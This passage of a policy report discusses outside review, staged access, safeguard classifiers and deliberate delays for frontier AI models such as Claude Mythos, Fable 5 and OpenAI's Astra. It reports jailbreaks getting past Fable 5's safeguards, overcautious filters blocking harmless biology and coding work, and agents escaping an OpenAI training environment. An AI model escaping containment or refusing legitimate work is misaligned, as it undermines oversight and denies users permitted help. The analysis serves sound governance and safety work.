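Better access would help reviewers catch omissions. A lab could let reviewers choose which employees to interview and draw their own random sample of logs, so that they don't have to rely on volunteers and on documents the company selected. METR has also asked Anthropic to record incidents more thoroughly and share them, because a company's statement that it found nothing alarming is weak evidence if it did not keep good records.

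Employees can report problems that outside reviewers miss. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report possible breaches of its policy, and the company has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. SB 53 also protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. During the pilot, METR asked whether anyone had reported a breach related to sabotage, and Anthropic said nobody had.

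A lab can ease the problem of short deadlines by starting the review before the model is finished. Suppose a thorough review takes 60 days. If it starts when the model is finished, the lab loses 60 days of its lead. If it starts 45 days earlier, with a draft of the argument and a saved version of the model, the lab loses only about 15 days, plus the time needed to check whatever changed at the end of training. The lab can also keep the same reviewer from one model to the next, though a long relationship may make the reviewer less critical.

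Every additional reviewer is another person who might leak secrets. A security audit is the most dangerous document to leak because it lists weaknesses a thief could exploit. But reviewers rarely need a copy of the model's weights. They can test the model through a restricted connection and read the most sensitive files on the lab's own computers. In the pilot, Anthropic at first shared its material with only a small team at METR. Limiting access this way protects secrets but leaves fewer people to do the review.

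Government reviewers also have problems with independence. In the American system, the director of the NSA has authority over both the standard for covered models and which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because no outsider can catch an error. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If politicians can influence the testers, a company might get a favourable result for its loyalty or a bad one for a public quarrel.

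The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, carry out the assessments. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. The security agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants the standards agency NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because nobody outside the government can currently tell why one company gets early access and another does not.

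An extra assessor would add time and expense, which the Federation considers manageable. A developer with a six-month lead could easily spare a few more weeks, but one that was only a few weeks ahead would have much more reason to refuse, and the present order allows it to.

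## Opening access in stages

Tests and outside reviews cannot fully predict what users will do with a model. Under staged access, a lab opens the model to successively larger groups and decides before each step whether to go ahead, so it can discover problems while few people are affected. The order of the groups also matters. If a model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, the lab can give it to people who will fix those flaws before releasing it to the public, where criminals could use it to exploit them.

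### The usual steps

Labs combine or skip steps, but a full sequence after internal deployment has four:

| Who gets access | Decision beforehand | Main safeguards | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Can they test the model without letting it or its secrets out? | Isolated test systems, confidentiality agreements, full logs | Close the testers' accounts |
| Vetted organizations | Do the benefits justify giving these users dangerous abilities? | Checks on each organization, agreed uses, monitoring | Remove one organization, or all of them |
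| A limited public | Do the filters stop misuse by people nobody has vetted? | Filters, account checks, low usage limits | Lower the limits or send risky requests to an older model |
| Everyone | Will the safeguards hold at full scale, against people who keep attacking them? | The same filters, rewards for reporting weaknesses, staff on call | Suspend the model and move customers to an older one |

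Before each stage begins, the lab should write down its conditions for expanding access and for restricting it again. Otherwise it may take a month with few problems as a reason to expand, even if hardly anyone used the model. Some models should stay at one stage permanently. Anthropic never planned to offer Claude Mythos Preview to everyone, but hoped to release later models with similar abilities once it had better safeguards.

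### GPT-2

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a text in fairly convincing English. In February it announced the model but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It instead published the weights of a version about a twelfth of the size. Two larger versions followed in May and August, and the full version in November.

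OpenAI used the months between releases to collect evidence. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, for example, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the largest version already public. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. OpenAI also reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Many researchers concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. GPT-2 was probably never very dangerous, since there was little misuse even after the full release, when staging could no longer have prevented it. OpenAI also had less control over the timing than it seemed to, because two graduate students published their own copy of the full-size model in August 2019, about ten weeks before OpenAI released the original.

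The method still had some value as practice. OpenAI learned how to share an unreleased model with outside researchers and how to use the results of one step to decide on the next.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger when it restricted Mythos Preview. It deployed the model internally, then gave a small group of outside customers access in April 2026. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic thought it was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

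Customers could get access only by invitation, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. WaveSpeedAI, an AI vendor, lists 11 launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

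Partners were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic supported this work with $100 million in usage credits, according to mythos.one, a personal website about the model. *Section 3*, an online summary of part of the model's system card, explains that Anthropic relied on vetting partners and on classifiers that monitored their use. However, a few of Anthropic's contractors got access without this vetting, through a flaw in its feedback platforms.

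By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, about 200 each on average. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that finding flaws was no longer the slowest part of the work. People still had to verify each flaw, report it to the software's maintainers, and write and install a patch. Many partners had also started using the model to write patches.

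On June 2, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many maintained software that other organizations depended on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

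In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for a general release, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, and said its new safeguards were robust enough. Those safeguards were probably almost complete on June 2, since Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on them during the month before launch. But outsiders could not tell from the two announcements what result had changed the company's mind. A lab can avoid that doubt by publishing its conditions for the next step in advance.

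### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a model publicly in less than three months.

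The release lasted three days. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic disputed the government's reasoning in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), arguing that new releases would essentially halt if every company had to recall a product over one narrow weakness. The company later tested the examples in Amazon's report and found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they could not already get. But the government had to judge the danger quickly, without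 an agreed scale for rating such findings, and could not yet know how much further the method would go.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government let some American organizations return to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back the next day. In the same period, the US asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

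### One model under two names

Anthropic kept this arrangement for its later models. On November 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and offered Claude Mythos 5.2 to organizations that apply for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, confirms that the two differ only in how permissive their safeguards are, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a request, a less capable model usually answers it instead. Flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 in most Claude applications, and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. An organization whose legitimate work is affected can apply to a verification programme for cybersecurity or one for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both programmes as recently expanded.

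Separate programmes let the lab remove only the safeguards that obstruct each group's work. In June, Anthropic planned a biology programme that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for approved researchers but keep the cybersecurity ones. A cancer researcher does not need a model that writes hacking tools, and keeping those safeguards also denies such a model to anyone who breaks into the researcher's account.

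The safeguards had little effect on Fable's performance on many tasks. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. But the safeguards sometimes interfere with work unrelated to hacking. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) calculated that cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on another test, Terminal-Bench, by 5.1 points, although the tasks did not involve cybersecurity.

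A lab that sells one model in two forms has to train and examine only one set of weights. But those weights contain all the dangerous abilities, so anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards may reach much of what Mythos can do. Training the hacking ability out of the public version would be safer in principle but difficult, because finding flaws in software takes much the same skills as writing and repairing it.

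Anthropic has given some defenders indirect access to a stronger model. As of September, Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests patches, ran on Mythos 5.1 and was available to all Claude Enterprise customers. They benefited from the model's work but could not give it arbitrary instructions.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI based access on the user's identity. In April 2026, a week after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that is more permissive for vetted security workers. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic had about 50 partners at the time.

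In an example published by OpenAI, a user asks for code that exploits a known flaw in widely used web software. The standard GPT-5.5 declines and offers something defensive, such as a program that checks whether a website runs a vulnerable version. For a verified user, the model builds a demonstration with a vulnerable server and working attack code, which a security team can use to test its defences.

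OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals must verify their identity and protect their accounts with hardware security keys, small physical devices they need to log in. This is sensible because an approved account is more useful to a criminal than an ordinary one. Approved companies must use the workspace or project that OpenAI has cleared.

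| | Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Trusted Access for Cyber, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| Users | About 50 organizations | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams planned |
| Way in | Invitation | Application and identity checks |
| Main weakness | Leaves out most defenders | Depends on judging many strangers correctly |

The difference is partly due to the models, since Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a large advance over what was then available. The two companies' approaches have since become more similar, as Anthropic now accepts applications and its programmes cover several models.

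Identity checks can show that an applicant is a real person with a job in security, but not what that person will do once approved. The lab therefore has to monitor the people it approves, and it should renew their approval regularly.

### The safeguards behind wider access

Once a lab cannot choose its users, it depends mainly on classifiers, the filters that check both requests and answers. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

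- **Prohibited uses**, such as making ransomware or sabotaging a water system. The filters should block all of these.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as testing a company's defences by attacking them. Professionals do this every day, but so do criminals, so Fable 5 blocks it.
- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as finding flaws that other available tools can already find. The filters allow many of these requests and block many others.
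- **Benign uses**, such as debugging or installing patches. The filters should allow these, but sometimes block them by mistake.

A filter cannot separate the groups perfectly, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. With a wide margin, a user who slips slightly past the filter usually gets only something harmless. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

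Account checks and usage limits slow down people who test the filters repeatedly. Suppose an attacker needs 5,000 attempts to find a weakness, and each account can make 100 suspicious requests a day before the lab suspends it for review. The attacker then needs at least 50 days or 50 accounts, and account checks make each new account harder to get.

**Stored records** help a lab detect attacks spread over many requests. Since June, Anthropic has required customers of its Mythos-class models to let it keep their traffic for 30 days. It logs each time a person opens the data and does not train on it. By November, eligible business customers could use Fable 5.2 without any storage until Anthropic finished a system to run the monitoring on the customer's own infrastructure. This exception protects confidential business data, but it leaves some use of the most capable public model with less monitoring.

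In a **bug bounty**, a lab pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Bounties work best if the lab can quickly tell a serious report from a trivial one. Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it.

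The same behaviour can score differently at different times. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw was new, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on such a scale, if Anthropic was right that other models could do the same.

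### Robustness and wrongful refusals

Anthropic published several encouraging results when it launched Fable 5:

- Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful uses.
- An outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak methods. Fable 5 complied with none.
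- The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a short initial testing period, but had not completed one.

The institute's progress deserves more weight than the bug bounty, because a thousand hours is only about six months of work for one person, and a popular model attracts far more effort than that in its first week. Anthropic thinks completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, so it aims to make them take so much time and effort to find that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

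In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Critical is the top level of the company's scale, so this does not rule out a high-severity jailbreak, one level below. paddo also points out that in Anthropic's own attack tests of the new model, every successful attack worked on the weaker fallback model, which answers flagged requests. A lab should therefore test the fallback model as carefully as the main one.

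The filters also stop a lot of legitimate work. At launch, they were triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5's sessions. At a million sessions a day, that could still mean almost 50,000 interruptions, nearly all of them for people who meant no harm. Some users were also affected more than others. Fable 5 at first passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, so a biologist might hardly have used Fable 5 at all. Silicon Canals reported that it could not even explain what a prion is. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

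The company has since reduced the problem. In August it changed the biology safeguards, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its tests. Fable 5.1's safeguards wrongly interrupted people less often than Fable 5's had at launch, and anyone could use the model to look for flaws in source code. Its safeguards still interrupted people more often than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

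In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz defends the strict filters. He argues that Anthropic would not have given the public the full model without them, so users would have had the weaker one all the time instead of about 5% of the time. This is a good argument for releasing early with strict filters, but it becomes less persuasive as the months pass and the lab has time to make the filters more precise.

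Users need to know when a safeguard has changed their results, because a researcher who unknowingly gets worse answers may draw wrong conclusions from them. Fable 5 users were told when another model answered a flagged cybersecurity or biology request, but not when a restriction on people developing large language models affected their results. *Behold Mythos!* recounts that this hidden restriction drew sharper criticism than the biology refusals and that Anthropic quickly changed course. A lab may worry that a visible safeguard helps attackers adjust, but hiding it harms every honest user it affects by mistake.

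### Worked example: 10,000 sessions without a failure

Suppose a lab gives a small group access to a model, and the group completes 10,000 sessions without a serious failure. How safe will the model be at a million sessions a day?

If a lab sees no serious failures in 10,000 independent sessions, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%. With a million sessions a day, there could still be up to about 300 serious failures daily.

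| Sessions without a failure | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day at a million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | Up to 300 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | Up to 30 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | Up to 3 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | Up to 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the sessions cannot show that. A single failure in the first 10,000 sessions would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000, or 470 a day. These limits also assume that the lab detects every failure. If its monitoring detects only half of them, the true rate could be up to about 6 in 10,000 even when no failures are detected in 10,000 sessions.

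A lab can use this calculation to decide how fast to expand. Going from 10,000 sessions to 100,000 risks up to about 30 failures in that step, while going directly to a million sessions a day risks up to about 300 on the first day. If other layers of protection, whether people or automated systems, stop 99% of failures before they do harm, about three of those 300 would still do harm.

For evidence about misuse, a lab needs testers who try hard to break the safeguards. Fifty organizations with 20 users each, all running ten sessions a day, would complete 10,000 sessions in one day, but if those users are honest security engineers, their sessions would reveal almost nothing about how well the filters resist criminals. Glasswing partners could not have tested Fable's filters in their ordinary work, because Anthropic had given them a model for the tasks that those filters block. Their use could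 still show whether the model misbehaved and how useful it was to defenders.

Attackers' failures are also not independent. The rate of successful attacks can stay near zero for weeks, then jump within hours when someone publishes a jailbreak that works for everybody. A lab therefore needs staff who can respond at any hour, however good its earlier figures were. Anthropic announced in June that it was setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

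### What staged access costs

A lab that restricts its best model gives up most of the customers who would pay for it. Strict safeguards also cost money after release. Anthropic acknowledged that requiring customers to accept 30 days of storage carries "real costs for us with customers".

The lab also decides who gets an advantage, and large companies that it already knows are the easiest to approach. Most of the named Glasswing launch partners were big American technology companies, and two of them, Amazon and Google, had invested heavily in Anthropic. The partners were reasonable choices because billions of people use their software, but their smaller rivals had no obvious way to apply at first. A lab can make the selection fairer by publishing its criteria, reserving places for small and foreign organizations, and letting those it rejects appeal to someone outside the sales team.

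Meanwhile, most defenders don't have access. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers would probably need the most advanced security tools. About 200 organizations had access to Mythos Preview or were about to get it, at most 0.2% of the estimated total.

Organizations outside the partner group still benefit when a partner repairs software that they also use. But an attacker can sometimes study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. A hospital with a small IT department may therefore face more danger for a few weeks after a flaw is fixed. Partners can reduce this risk by coordinating their announcements and helping slower organizations install the patches.

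Despite these drawbacks, limiting access at first is better than releasing such a model to everyone at once, because criminals would then receive it on the same day as the hospital. But the drawbacks are a reason not to keep the group small and closed. Anthropic's expansion from 50 partners to 200 within two months was better than keeping the original list, and an application process is better still if the lab has enough people to assess the applications.

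### Taking access back

Staged access works only if the lab can return to an earlier stage. It can do this with a hosted model because the weights stay on its own servers. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and began cutting off all its customers' access to two models that day. Anthropic said one of those models was available to hundreds of millions of people.

The order behind the suspension concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not identify them quickly enough and had to cut off Americans as well, including security teams using Mythos 5 for defence. A lab that may need to withdraw access from some users has to know who they are beforehand. It should also keep an older model running, as Anthropic did, so that customers can continue at least part of their work.

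Even if the lab withdraws the model completely, users keep the answers they have already received, including any attack code, and competitors keep any models they have trained on those answers.

Published weights are much harder to control because the developer cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can do whatever a thief could do with stolen weights. OpenAI could pause between releasing versions of GPT-2, but it could not take back any version it had published.

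A lab can offer a model as a hosted service first, learn what people use it for and which faults are common, and publish the weights later. But a good safety record with filters in place is weak evidence that the model is safe without them. Before publishing, the lab would have to show that the model is acceptably safe even after users remove its filters and train away its refusals, and that it will remain so as people find new uses for it.

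## Deciding how long to delay

Testing, outside review and restricted access all reduce a lab's lead over its rivals, so the lab has to decide how much of that lead to give up. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in August 2026 that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of aiming for a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A lab that takes this advice sets the standards first and releases the model once it has met them. It still needs to estimate its lead so that it can do the most important work first and prepare for a rival to catch up.

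### Estimating a lead

Public test scores give the easiest estimate of a lab's lead, but in November 2026 that estimate was badly wrong. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 points, five more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic seemed to be ahead by 5 ÷ 14 of a year, or about 4.3 months.

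On November 17, eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly matched it. A frontier model takes longer than eight days to build, so OpenAI must have finished or nearly finished Astra by the time Fable 5.2 came out. A lab's lead depends on what its rivals are about to release, and the scores, though correct, had measured only the gap between released models.

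A more careful estimate takes a few more steps:

1. Choose the ability that makes the model dangerous, such as hacking, because a lab can be far ahead in one area and level in another.
2. Convert the gap between released models into time, using both the long-term trend and the fastest recent pace.
3. Subtract the time by which rivals' private models are probably ahead of their public ones.
4. Add the time a rival will probably spend on testing before release, which may be almost nothing if the rival is careless.
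5. Repeat the estimate whenever a rival announces or releases something.

For the third step, a lab can start with how long its own staff usually have a model before customers do. If that is two months, its rivals' staff may have models two months early too. Suppose Anthropic had assumed this in November, and had also allowed for progress at twice the usual speed. Its five-point lead would then represent about two months, and the rival's private model would offset that lead. Anthropic should therefore have estimated its lead at between zero and four months.

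Even such a wide range is useful for planning. A lab that overestimates its lead may have important work unfinished when its rival catches up, while underestimating the lead may cause it to skip tests it had time to run. The lab can guard against both mistakes by planning for the short end of the range and continuing to work if the rival takes longer.

### Measuring progress before release

Labs could estimate leads better if they published a measure of their progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one in November. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his measure comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each token in a test text, the model gives a probability to the token that really comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

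loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

Perplexity is a more intuitive way to express the same result. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better for both.

Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss figures and acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, and the chart also shows an internal model. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026, it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

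That change makes it harder to convert a gap in loss into months of lead. If one lab's loss is 0.02 lower than another's, its lead is about 11 months at the old pace but only about seven weeks at the new one. A lab that still used the old trend could plan a year of careful work and lose its lead within two months.

The measure is also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI tested its models on text from its private code, and rivals cannot run their models on that text unless OpenAI shares it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with the equivalent curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a rival could catch up in dangerous abilities without any change in its loss.

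A lab's speed matters as well as its position. In autumn 2026, METR studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic was concerned that the evidence could speed up other developers. This concern is fair, but the redactions leave rivals and the public to estimate leads without some of the best evidence.

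### Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads

Anthropic has made the most specific public promise about using a lead to delay. The promise applies if the company has developed, or is about to develop, a model past its threshold for automated research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

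Anthropic's promise takes effect only when the company concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. It changed its definition of that threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold has been difficult to define precisely. The July version excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress steady, because Anthropic thinks a steady trend may well continue rather than accelerate. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. That sounds close to the threshold, but outsiders cannot trigger the promise.

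Clear evidence about rivals' unreleased models is very hard to get, as the November case shows. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the promise applies and will have to use its best judgement. The policy also doesn't define "soon". If a rival is probably nine months behind but might be only three, Anthropic could reasonably decide that the promise applies or that it doesn't.

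The safety argument has to broadly follow Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which include strong protection against theft and evidence that the model does not have dangerous goals. This demanding standard is the most valuable part of the promise.

Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence of a lead, but it may end the delay as soon as it stops believing it has one. Doubt about the lead therefore counts against both starting a delay and continuing it. The company could correct this by promising to continue a delay until it has clear evidence that a competitor has caught up.

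Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

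Suppose three labs are about to cross the threshold together, and one of them is careless. Anthropic's first promise does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and its second does not apply because the careless lab has no strong safety argument. Anthropic therefore promises no delay in a close race like this, when a delay may be most needed. It does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises do not cover.

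The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make most of these judgements. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if a major reason for going ahead is that competitors would create much of the risk anyway. This check is useful because a company in a race will find that reason tempting. But the board can change the policy on management's proposal, after consulting the trust.

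### The promise Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what other developers did. Under its new policy, it promises some precautions unconditionally and only recommends the more ambitious ones to the industry. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the change as dialling back an agreement to pause.

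Anthropic's main defence is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful one stops while the others continue, it may lose its influence and its ability to study the most capable models, and the public may be no safer. In its announcement, Anthropic added that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer studies were also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also acted slowly, so Anthropic could not expect them to make its rivals stop too.

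Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, also defended the change. He pointed out that the old policy had always allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors went ahead without comparable ones, though he accepted that Anthropic had let people see it as a firmer promise.

The exception makes the old promise weaker than it looked, but Anthropic gave up the promise before it needed the exception. The company says in its new policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". A promise to pause is valuable mainly because it holds even when pausing hurts the developer, and anyone who trusted Anthropic to keep its promise in that case has grounds to feel misled.

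Anthropic's own history also partly supports the critics. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to build better filters against biological weapons, because staff had to treat the safeguards as requirements for a launch. The new policy replaces some of that pressure with a roadmap of public goals, which are easier to miss than requirements, and the company will grade its own progress on them.

Still, the old promise had a fault, because it would eventually have required safeguards that Anthropic thought might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining those safeguards so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it was right to reject that. A promise with a time limit might have been a better compromise. For example, Anthropic could have promised to pause for up to three months whatever its rivals did, and to pause for longer only if they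 paused too. A careless rival would then have gained at most three months, and Anthropic would still have had a strong reason to prepare its safeguards early.

### The delays of 2026

In August, OpenAI tested the effect of pausing alone. Days earlier, Anthropic had said its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

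The decision was quick. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how test results from a few days in early August led the company to conclude that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It announced this the next day. Including the measures it had already taken after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped several kinds of work:

- It immediately paused frontier models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.
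- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and tested the model's behaviour in smaller runs first.

OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. The measures provided stronger isolation and much wider monitoring. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, which gave priority to the research that might justify restarting the rest. Other labs should give safety work the same priority.

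The held run began on August 28, ten days after OpenAI announced the hold. Not For Private Gain (2026) objects that the company still hadn't updated its *Preparedness Framework* to specify the safeguards for a Critical model, and was improvising them. OpenAI had described new safeguards on August 18, but it had not published a test they had to pass, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the run went ahead because the work was done or because OpenAI had waited long enough.

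Twenty-three days later, an agent got out of a training environment again. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 and abandoned the model involved. The August work had evidently improved detection much more than containment. Taking frontier training offline, as the company did after the second pause, is a more fundamental fix.

Not For Private Gain recounts that on June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by agents to the hacking tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". Stopping that one set of tests for a week or two at that point would have been far less disruptive than the pauses that followed.

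Together, the two-week pause and the September pause lasted about 25 days. OpenAI nevertheless had a model level with Anthropic's best public one on Epoch's index by mid-November. This is good evidence that a leading lab can stop important work for a few weeks and remain competitive, though OpenAI might have been ahead without the pauses, and the evidence doesn't extend to a pause of a year. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom thinks a pause can also help a company keep its staff. He told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without one.

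During 2026, Anthropic suspended only its higher-risk training environments and continued other training. This delays less training than a full pause, but it works only if the lab can tell which environments are dangerous. Anthropic's reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about faulty environments.

In November, Anthropic went further and delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could become longer over time. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day.

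In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) argues that Anthropic's 14-day wait is far too short. He imagines that self-improving AI takes six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level, in which case six waits would add only 84 days. Anthropic calls the wait a first small step and an experiment. It may be useful as an experiment, because the company will learn how to keep a model out of one kind of work while allowing others, but it gains only a third as much time as the six-week training delay.

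### What a board can do

Managers ordered the pauses described above, but a board can also order one. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's parent nonprofit, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. He added that its requests for more information had delayed models many other times, and that the company had not resisted when the committee used its authority.

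This is better evidence than the written rules because it shows that the committee has used its power. But in the quoted testimony, Kolter does not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what changed in the meantime. A company may also accept a one-week delay much more readily than a six-month one.

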